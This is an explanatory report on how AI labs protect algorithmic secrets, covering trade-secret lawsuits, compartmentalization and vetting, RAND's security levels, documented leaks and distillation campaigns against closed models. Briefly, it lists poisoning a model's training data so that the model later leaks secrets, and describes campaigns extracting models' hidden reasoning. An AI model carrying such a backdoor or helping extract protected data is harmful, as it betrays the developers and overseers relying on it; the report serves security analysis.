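Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint also alleged that OpenAI had encouraged a new hire to discuss his work for his previous employer. On June 15, Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers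 knew Li might have disclosed confidential information, as South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

This ruling leaves companies considerable freedom to question job candidates. Interviewers routinely ask candidates what they have worked on, and an experienced researcher can learn a lot from a short answer. A candidate who says too much may have broken their NDA, but under Lin's reasoning, a company that merely receives the information has not misappropriated it. An interviewer who pressed for details they knew to be secret would be in a weaker legal position.

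In July 2026 xAI gave notice that it would appeal. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that hours later OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, arguing that the case "should never have been filed".

### Proving that a competitor used a secret

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that its secrets had influenced OpenAI's models. In older industries, the product sometimes contains evidence of the theft. Beck Reed Riden recounts that Autodesk, which makes design software, was able to pursue a competitor whose program had the same unusual bugs as Autodesk's.

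In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, WeRide accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of taking source code to a new company, AllRide. WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code, so it relied partly on timing. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after the hardware head's last day at WeRide, and an expert said that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

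Both arguments are harder to make about language models. Suppose a competitor hires the researcher who knows about the optimizer, and two months later the competitor's pretraining improves sharply. The researcher may have shared the method, but the competitor may also have found it independently, read about something similar or bought more chips. Customers would see only a better model, and even developers often cannot explain which part of the training produced a given ability. The old employer might find out from the competitor's code and internal messages, but it has to allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss before it can demand them.

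Companies can therefore act more effectively against people who take files than against those who remember ideas. Copying left traces in xAI's logs, and a court could order Li to delete the files. If he had memorized a method and explained it to a colleague at OpenAI, there would probably have been no log entry and no file to delete.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple has made more progress against OpenAI than xAI did. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer. It accuses them of conspiring to extract secrets about product design, manufacturing, testing and suppliers from former Apple employees, to help OpenAI develop its own devices. Hundreds of people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. A similar argument had just succeeded against xAI.

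At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's confidential information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device and storage system that might contain its secrets. Apple's lawyer replied that the company wanted to examine only a small number of employees. Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Apple would still have to prove misappropriation to win damages, because agreeing not to use a secret is not an admission of having used it.

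Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had moved more than a hundred secret files to personal accounts, including some about at least one unreleased OpenAI device, and had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. OpenAI has asked for time to investigate and may bring its own claims. It has also asked Davila to dismiss Apple's lawsuit. The trial is set for July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

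## Code names, restricted access and staff vetting

A company can sue only after a secret leaks, and it may then be unable to prove who used it. Companies therefore also limit how many of their staff know each secret. If a lab tells only the fifty people training its next model about a new optimizer, its other researchers cannot reveal it.

### Why companies limit who knows

Suppose that n people know a secret and that each independently has a chance p of leaking it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is

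(1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 61% for 50 people and under 1% for 500. A company that wanted a 90% chance of keeping the secret could tell only ten people.

Nobody knows p, the yearly chance that a given person will reveal a secret, for AI companies. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar formula to estimate it for three American scandals that insiders exposed. The estimate was about 4 in a million for both the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. For the FBI's flawed forensic tests, it was about 2.5 in 10,000. Even at that higher rate, 500 people would have an 88% chance of keeping a secret for a year.

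But Grimes chose his figures to make these estimates as low as possible. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, though far fewer probably did, and this lowered the estimated chance that any one of them would leak it. Exposing a government program also takes much more resolve than telling a friend at another lab how a training method works.

Contrary to the assumption of independence, staff influence one another and react to the same events. A round of layoffs or a dispute over safety may make many people willing to talk in the same year. Suppose p, each person's chance of leaking in a given year, is 0.2% in nine years out of ten and 8.2% in the tenth, which still averages 1%. A group of 500 would then get through about one year in three without a leak, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if p were 1% every year. In the bad year, about 41 people would leak.

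Each person's chance of leaking may also depend on the size of the group. A leaker would be easier to identify in a team of ten than among 500 people, and might feel more responsible for the secret, so small teams could be even safer than the formula implies. The formula covers only leaks by individuals. A hacker who broke into a shared server could get everything at once, whether ten people used it or 500.

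Compartmentalization means dividing a company's secrets so that each person can reach only the parts their work needs. Suppose a company splits 500 researchers into ten groups of 50 and gives each group a different tenth of its know-how. If each researcher has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, about four of the ten parts will leak that year on average. The chance that none leaks is under 1%, but the chance that all ten leak is about one in 11,000. Dividing the know-how limits how much each leak reveals, but it does not make a leak less likely. It also cannot protect an insight as short and widely needed as the attention formula.

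### Code names, admission lists and project NDAs

Code names let people discuss a project without revealing what it is about. A visitor who sees "Alpine review, 3 p.m." on the screen outside a meeting room learns less than one who sees "new optimizer review". The name should have nothing to do with the project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies also keep the list matching names to projects secret.

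A code name does not hide that a project exists, who works on it or how important it is to the company. Once outsiders learn what the name refers to, they can make sense of older documents that mention it. Rumors about an OpenAI project called Strawberry circulated through August and into September 2024, as NewsX recounts, before the company released it as o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Journalists and competitors could not tell from the name how OpenAI had trained the model, but they could use it to connect separate pieces of information.

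The company also needs a list of who may know about each project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a scheme in which the list gives each person's name and what they may open, every change needs approval, and the company's software enforces the list. Somebody also has to check regularly that the permissions on the company's systems match the list, since people who change teams often keep their old permissions. If xAI had kept a narrower list, Xuechen Li, the engineer it sued, would have had less to copy.

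People who join a project may have to sign an NDA specific to it, which can use the code name instead of describing the technique. Employees' contracts already require confidentiality, so the extra NDA adds little to that duty. But the company can use it to alert them that the project is more sensitive than most, and the signed NDA is a record that they were told, which could help the company in a trade-secret case.

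### Labels, logs and altered copies

A label such as "restricted" on a document shows readers how to handle it. Software can also act on labels, for example by refusing to copy a restricted file to a personal cloud account. At stricter levels of security, the operating system also tracks anything derived from a labeled file, so a renamed copy stays restricted. Labels also show a thief which files are worth taking. If staff label everything "highly restricted" to be safe, their colleagues will soon stop paying attention to the labels.

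Companies also log who opens, copies and sends files. xAI found Li's copying in its logs, but only after he had left. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend software that learns how each employee normally works and raises an alert when, say, someone starts downloading files from several projects at once.

Logs can also help a company trace a leak. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff feed news stories about the company into a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the system finds files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A list of people with access may not identify the source. If 200 people could open a file, nearly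 all of them are innocent, and the source may be someone else who heard about it in conversation.

A company can narrow down who leaked a document by giving each reader a slightly different copy, a trick known as a canary trap. If nine sentences can each be worded in two ways, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible versions, enough for 500 readers. When a passage appears in the press, the company looks up who had that version. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails with different patterns of single and double spaces between sentences.

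A leaker can defeat the trap by paraphrasing, and two leakers can find the differences between their copies by comparing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that companies might also plant slightly altered training recipes or settings. This is riskier in a research group, because a colleague who trusted a false learning rate could waste an expensive training run.

### Background checks

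Before a new hire starts, many employers pay a screening company to verify the person's identity, degrees and previous jobs and to search criminal records. Some also check credit history, because people in debt may be easier to bribe. Applicants for a US government security clearance also have to report their foreign contacts, travel, finances and drug use. For the highest clearances, investigators interview the applicants and people who know them. The government can also search intelligence files, which private employers cannot, and it continues to check records after granting a clearance.

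The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from frontier labs, has written a draft standard meant to come as close to this as a private company can. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of vetting. The lowest requires only baseline checks, while the top two include interviews with the employee and with references. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help.

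*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats careful vetting as evidence of lower risk, but warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the danger, because foreign agents are hard to catch. An agent with a real degree, a clean record and good references would pass an ordinary check. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include better background checks among the areas where companies and governments should cooperate, but the experts they consulted did not rank such checks among the top ten priorities.

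The law limits what employers may check and how they may use the results. A US employer needs an applicant's written permission to get a background report from a screening company. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy so that they can correct mistakes. Most employers in California must make a conditional job offer before asking about criminal convictions. The state also restricts credit checks but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would include many research jobs at frontier labs. Federal law forbids most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests.

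Employers also may not reject people because of their national origin. They generally can't reject permanent residents for not being citizens either, unless a law, executive order or government contract requires it. This matters for labs that might want staff with government clearances, which normally only citizens can get. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born elsewhere, so a lab that required citizenship would also lose much of its talent.

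Even a fairly accurate check would flag many more innocent people than spies, because spies are rare. Suppose two of 2,000 applicants are spies, and a check detects 80% of spies but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, fewer than two spies. If it relied on foreign relatives or travel, most of those 100 would be immigrants or their children. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had put scientists of Chinese descent under suspicion. The official who ended it said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but acknowledged that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

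### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report on algorithmic insights combines these tools into five levels of security. Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by filling in worksheets on their own time. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Participants judged which attacks each attacker could carry out and which defenses would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

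Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and should protect against a more capable attacker. The table leaves out most of the purely technical measures.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main additions for staff and secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | NDAs that explicitly cover insights |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
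| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, admission lists and their own NDAs; document labels; new-hire screening |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, altered copies, two-person access, reporting of relationships, approval for foreign travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | Staff with government clearances or equivalent vetting, tighter travel limits, no remote work on insights, possibly housing on site |

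The report shows how compartments work by following one request through every level. Dr. Chen selects training data at an imaginary company and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the recipe is in a secure repository, but any employee can open it. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part relevant to her work.

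At level 3, the other team is code-named ALPINE and Chen's team SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. At level 4, two people have to approve the summary, and Chen's copy carries a marker that identifies her. At level 5, Chen does not know who works on ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators, two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive.

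Chen can get a useful answer at every level, but from level 2 on, someone else decides what is relevant to her work. If the summary leaves out an odd result that she would have recognized, neither team may ever find out. At level 5, she has to repeat the whole procedure to ask a simple follow-up question.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many companies may already meet the first two levels, which match ordinary good practice. Level 3 starts to constrain daily work, though defense contractors already follow similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates and might require government help. RAND has parallel levels for protecting model weights. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could reach level 3 of these in about a year, level 4 in two to three years, and level 5 in at least five years.

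The Decoder writes that DeepSeek's employees reportedly have to surrender their passports and can no longer travel freely outside China. The Chinese government has also reportedly advised AI professionals to avoid the United States unless a trip is essential. Such limits would make it harder for a foreign company or intelligence service to approach these workers in person.

The levels are a rough guide based on expert opinion, and nobody has tested them against a record of actual leaks. The group also knew more about security than about research. Four participants listed security engineering as their expertise, four security leadership and three attacks that use human sources, but only one listed AI research. They were better placed to judge how a spy might approach Dr. Chen than how much the precautions would harm her work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which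 insights deserve which level.

### OpenAI's information tenting

The Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing several people close to OpenAI, that the company used a system called "information tenting", in which employees could get information about a project only after being admitted to it. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, during the development of o1, only staff cleared for Strawberry could discuss the project in shared parts of the office.

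OpenAI also began requiring fingerprint scans for some areas and moved its most sensitive technology to computers with no internet connection. Its other internal systems blocked internet connections by default, so a program could send data out only through an approved connection. These restrictions make it harder to smuggle out a file of weights, but they don't stop an employee from describing a method over the phone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI strengthened its staff vetting, but gives no details of the new checks.

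OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. It accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Limiting staff access to projects, known as tenting, could not have prevented this, because distillation requires only a model's outputs. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, a spokesperson told the Financial Times that OpenAI was investing heavily in security "as we seek to lead the industry". The company denied that it was responding to a particular incident.

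On RAND's scale, the code name and the project clearances belong to level 3, and the fingerprint scans and isolated computers to level 4. But a company has to meet all the requirements of a level to reach it, and too little is public about OpenAI's other measures to rate the company.

### METR's confidentiality policy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has to protect the secrets of competing developers because they give it access to unreleased models. According to its published description of its rules as of February 17, 2026, METR sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organization. It puts the level at the start of document titles and Slack channel names so that nobody has to remember it.

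When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal code name such as "playful-panda". Staff use the name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the company. Only the researchers evaluating the model can see its answers. They work in a private copy of METR's code, so colleagues cannot use changes to the shared version to work out what is being tested.

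METR checks applicants' backgrounds and references. Each new employee then gets individual training, which includes practice answering sensitive questions from a colleague. The policy lists standard replies and easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting room's display, or betting in a public prediction market on something they know about from work.

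One of the listed mistakes is confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model. If a journalist asks about five companies, and an employee says "no" to four and "no comment" to the fifth, the journalist can guess that the fifth has given METR a model. To avoid this, the employee has to give the same reply all five times.

METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews each one, and praises people who handle information carefully. Staff are more likely to report their own mistakes if they expect a review rather than punishment. METR has strict rules about developers' models, but it makes its own methods widely available to its staff and eventually publishes much of that work.

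### What the restrictions cost researchers

OpenAI's staff found the first version of tenting hard to work with. One person familiar with the rules told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". SiliconANGLE reports that collaboration between teams became harder and development slower. The same person said OpenAI later began giving more people access to the particular things they needed without telling them everything else. This takes more work, because somebody has to decide what each person needs.

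Compartments prevent many researchers from discussing their work with each other. A staff of 500 researchers contains 124,750 possible pairs. If a company splits them into ten closed groups of 50, only 12,250 pairs, about a tenth, can still discuss their work freely. Most of the other pairs would never have talked anyway, but nobody can know in advance which of them would have solved a problem together. Two teams may also spend months on the same failed idea because neither can tell the other about it.

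Compartments can also weaken security work. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends dividing the staff who filter harmful material out of training data, so that no insider understands all the filters. But it acknowledges that this lowers productivity and could make the filters worse. It also argues that companies fail to adopt many security measures because of the extra effort, and calls for research into making them easier to use.

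RAND's experts disagreed sharply about security measures that would seriously harm productivity or company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have these drawbacks, but they differed on whether the protection was worth it for a given company. Experts from traditional cybersecurity also questioned whether physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or cost-effective, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against foreign governments.

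Nobody seems to have measured how much these rules slow AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets as an open question and suggests studying how secure facilities slow down government projects.

The benefit of telling fewer people depends heavily on p, the chance that each person leaks. For a rough calculation, suppose a leak shortens a company's lead by four months, as immediate publication did in the earlier example of a new training method. If p is 1%, telling 50 people instead of 500 cuts the chance of a leak within a year from over 99% to about 40%. On average, that saves about 2.4 months of lead, so the restriction is worthwhile unless it slows the company's research by more than that over the year. If p is the rate Grimes estimated for the FBI scandal, the restriction saves only about 12 days. A company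 could better estimate its own rate by keeping a log of slips, as METR does, although the log would miss any leak that nobody noticed.

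## How confidential information gets out

Information can leave a company in someone's memory, on a drive, in an email to a journalist or through the product itself, and the route largely determines what gets out.

| Route | What usually gets out | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Talk between researchers | Short insights, the size of a model, news of projects | Details of GPT-4, 2023 |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how, including what failed | OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic, 2021 |
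| Deliberate disclosure | Policies, strategy, internal disputes | A Google strategy memo, 2023 |
| Accidental release | Code, drafts, unreleased features | Anthropic's Claude Code, 2026 |
| Partners | Whatever the company lent them, including weights | Meta's LLaMA, 2023, and a Mistral model, 2024 |
| Theft by insiders or intruders | Files and messages | Google's data-center designs, 2022–23 |
| Inference from the product | Abilities and parts of the design | Distillation, alleged since 2025 |

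### RAND's list of 44 routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight, grouped into nine categories. Ten involve breaking into computer systems through software flaws, stolen passwords or faulty access controls. Another 18 involve surveillance, network access or physical access to equipment. The rest involve people (seven), AI systems (five) and suppliers (four).

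Of these routes, 38 come from RAND's earlier report on model weights. The other six are specific to insights, mainly because people can see, hear and remember an insight. They are former employees, elicitation (steering a friendly conversation to get someone to reveal more than they intended), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

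AI tools can also accidentally expose information that a company restricts to certain employees. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest a restricted method to an engineer who doesn't have permission to open the original file.

RAND's experts judged which routes were feasible for each of the five types of attacker in its security levels. They thought even amateurs, at level 1, could exploit exposed passwords, configuration errors, former employees, staff who are deceived, and tampered open-source software. These routes work mostly because the defender makes mistakes. Workshop participants worried most about people, especially employees who say too much in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events.

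A company can use such ratings to check whether it has overlooked a route that experienced defenders take seriously. The ratings don't measure how often anyone uses a route. The experts answered yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a high score means many experts thought an attack was feasible. Two attacks could both get the top score even if every expert thought one would work every time and the other only one time in ten. The group's concern about people may partly reflect its inclusion of specialists in attacks that use human sources. Because the list is about attackers, it has no separate entry for an employee who takes a document to a journalist.

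### Talk, job changes and disclosure to the press

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size. That June, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight networks of 220 billion weights each. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis described sixteen networks of about 111 billion each. Both add up to nearly 1.8 trillion weights. OpenAI has not confirmed either description, and neither source said who had supplied the figures. The similar totals suggest a common origin, and the breakdowns may differ because details changed as people repeated them. A competitor could have learned roughly what OpenAI had built, but would still have needed the data, code and settings to reproduce it.

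Researchers who change jobs take much more with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not recognize that something they know is proprietary. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, some of whom had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws. OpenAI had already published papers on both, and it has not publicly accused the founders of taking secrets. But the founders had practical experience of training a model like GPT-3, which few people outside OpenAI had at the time. Lawsuits over departing staff, such as xAI's, tend to focus on copied files rather than this kind of experience.

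People who go to the press usually want to expose a company's conduct or influence its decisions, so they mostly disclose policies and plans, such as OpenAI's exit agreements and Google DeepMind's publication rules. Somebody who wanted to sell a training method would have little reason to contact a newspaper. In April 2023 the Google engineer Luke Sernau circulated a memo inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over openly available models. Somebody shared it on a public chat server, and SemiAnalysis published it on May 4. The memo drew wide attention, but it mostly discussed work that was already public, so competitors learned more about opinion inside Google than about its methods.

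### Accidental releases

On March 30, 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding assistant, through npm, a public library from which programmers install software. Companies usually scramble the code of such programs before publishing it. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that this version included a source map, a file that translates the scrambled code back into readable form. An outside engineer noticed the file and posted the decoded program online. The program had nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026).

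Anthropic removed the package, but by then people had copied the code on the programming site GitHub more than 40,000 times. The company called the release "a packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data. The code showed how Anthropic gives its model tools and instructions, and it contained references to unannounced features. It did not include the model's weights, which stay on servers.

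Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had mistakenly left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model known internally as Mythos and Capybara. Anthropic announced the model in April, so the draft gave competitors little advance notice. They also learned from it that the company considered the model an unusual cybersecurity risk.

Mistakes like these are common outside AI too. RAND's earlier report found that organizations accidentally disclosed the information themselves in more than 11% of reported US data breaches. After an accidental release, every competitor can usually read the same material, so none gains an advantage over the others. The company can also learn exactly what it lost, which is often impossible after a theft.

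### Models lent to researchers and customers

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. On March 3, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them over a network with no central server from which Meta could have them deleted. Each approved researcher had received a complete copy, so any one of them could make the weights public.

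Meta asked several websites to take down copies or links, but said it would continue to give researchers access. It has never publicly identified the leaker. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse before the release. By then, programmers had adapted the models to run on ordinary computers and built many new models from them. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially.

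A model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked through a customer. On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Other users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The files were a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had trained starting from Llama 2.

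Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a file. This can discourage customers from leaking a file, but it cannot retrieve one that people have already downloaded. Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model, and Mensch suggested that the uploader credit the company. In February Mistral released a stronger model, which made the leaked one less valuable.

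Both leaks involved weights that the recipient had permission to hold, so better protection of the developers' own servers would not have prevented either.

### Theft by insiders and intruders

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models, including designs for its chips. According to the indictment, Google did not detect his uploads until December 2023, about 19 months after the first. By then he had founded his own company in China.

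Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and added charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

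On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum for a single theft count is ten years. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

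The Ding case shows that even a disorganized insider could copy files from one of the world's largest technology companies for a long time. It is weaker evidence of what a competitor can gain from them. Ding took infrastructure plans, which are useful mainly to someone who can build a data center, and nobody is publicly known to have built a competing system from them.

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, early in 2023, and had stolen details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

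### How distillation works

A competitor can also learn from a closed model by using it. In distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The developer of the student writes many prompts about the abilities it wants, such as programming, and collects the teacher's answers. It discards bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, by reducing

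L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, T is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer, and p is the student's probability for the token yₜ at position t, given everything before it. This is the pretraining loss described earlier, calculated on another model's text.

A student model learns more if its training data includes the probabilities the teacher model gave to possible tokens. The teacher might have given "doctor" a probability of 60% and "physician" 35%, but the finished answer contains only "doctor". Companies that sell closed models usually release few or none of these probabilities. Many also hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because a student can learn more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this hidden text "protected reasoning".

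A developer can also have the teacher score the student's answers against a list of criteria, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. This training may use none of the teacher's own answers.

Outputs do not reveal the teacher's code, training data, learning rate or failed experiments. They reveal very little about its weights, though researchers have used ordinary paid access to recover one component of some OpenAI models, the embedding matrix. The experts consulted for RAND's earlier report disagreed widely about how much further such attacks could go. A distilled student is therefore a different model with some similar abilities. It can copy the teacher's mistakes, and it may do poorly on tasks that the prompts did not cover.

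### Copying or ordinary use

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors that distill its models by using fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and getting around its ban on commercial use in China. It argues that these competitors quickly and cheaply get what others spent heavily to develop, and that the resulting models are unlikely to keep its safeguards against misuse.

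Defenders of distillation can reply that the customer paid for the answers. The US Copyright Office does not register text written entirely by AI, so a developer would struggle to claim copyright in its model's answers. Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, although lying to obtain access might count as improper means. Frontier labs also trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report for the state-run *Global Times* that China's Ministry of Commerce has called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and has accused the United States of a double standard.

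Much of the disagreement is about whether the wrong lies in how someone obtains a model's answers or in how they use them. Opening thousands of accounts under false names deceives the provider, whatever the answers are used for. It is harder to say whether training a competing model on openly bought answers would also be wrong, and the provider's main argument against it is its contract.

A model can also learn from another by accident. The internet now contains a lot of text written by AI, and developers include it in their training data along with everything else they collect. A model's answers may therefore resemble those of ChatGPT or Claude even if its developer never sent either one a prompt.

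### Accusations in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no figures. DeepSeek responded that September, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. The company's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated text.

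Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made accusations against Chinese developers in February 2026. Anthropic's were the most detailed. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based this on network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

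In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, so any one account could look normal. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert who dismissed the claim as an attempt to hold back China's progress. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published.

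Anthropic published larger figures in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports them for five of the seven developers that Anthropic accused. The figures cover different periods, so the daily averages in the last column are easier to compare than the totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
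| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that Chinese firms had targeted American models since at least late 2024. They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound" and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them.

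OpenAI reported on September 30 that it had disrupted a campaign that began in early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It said the operators had not broken its encryption or entered a database. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence.

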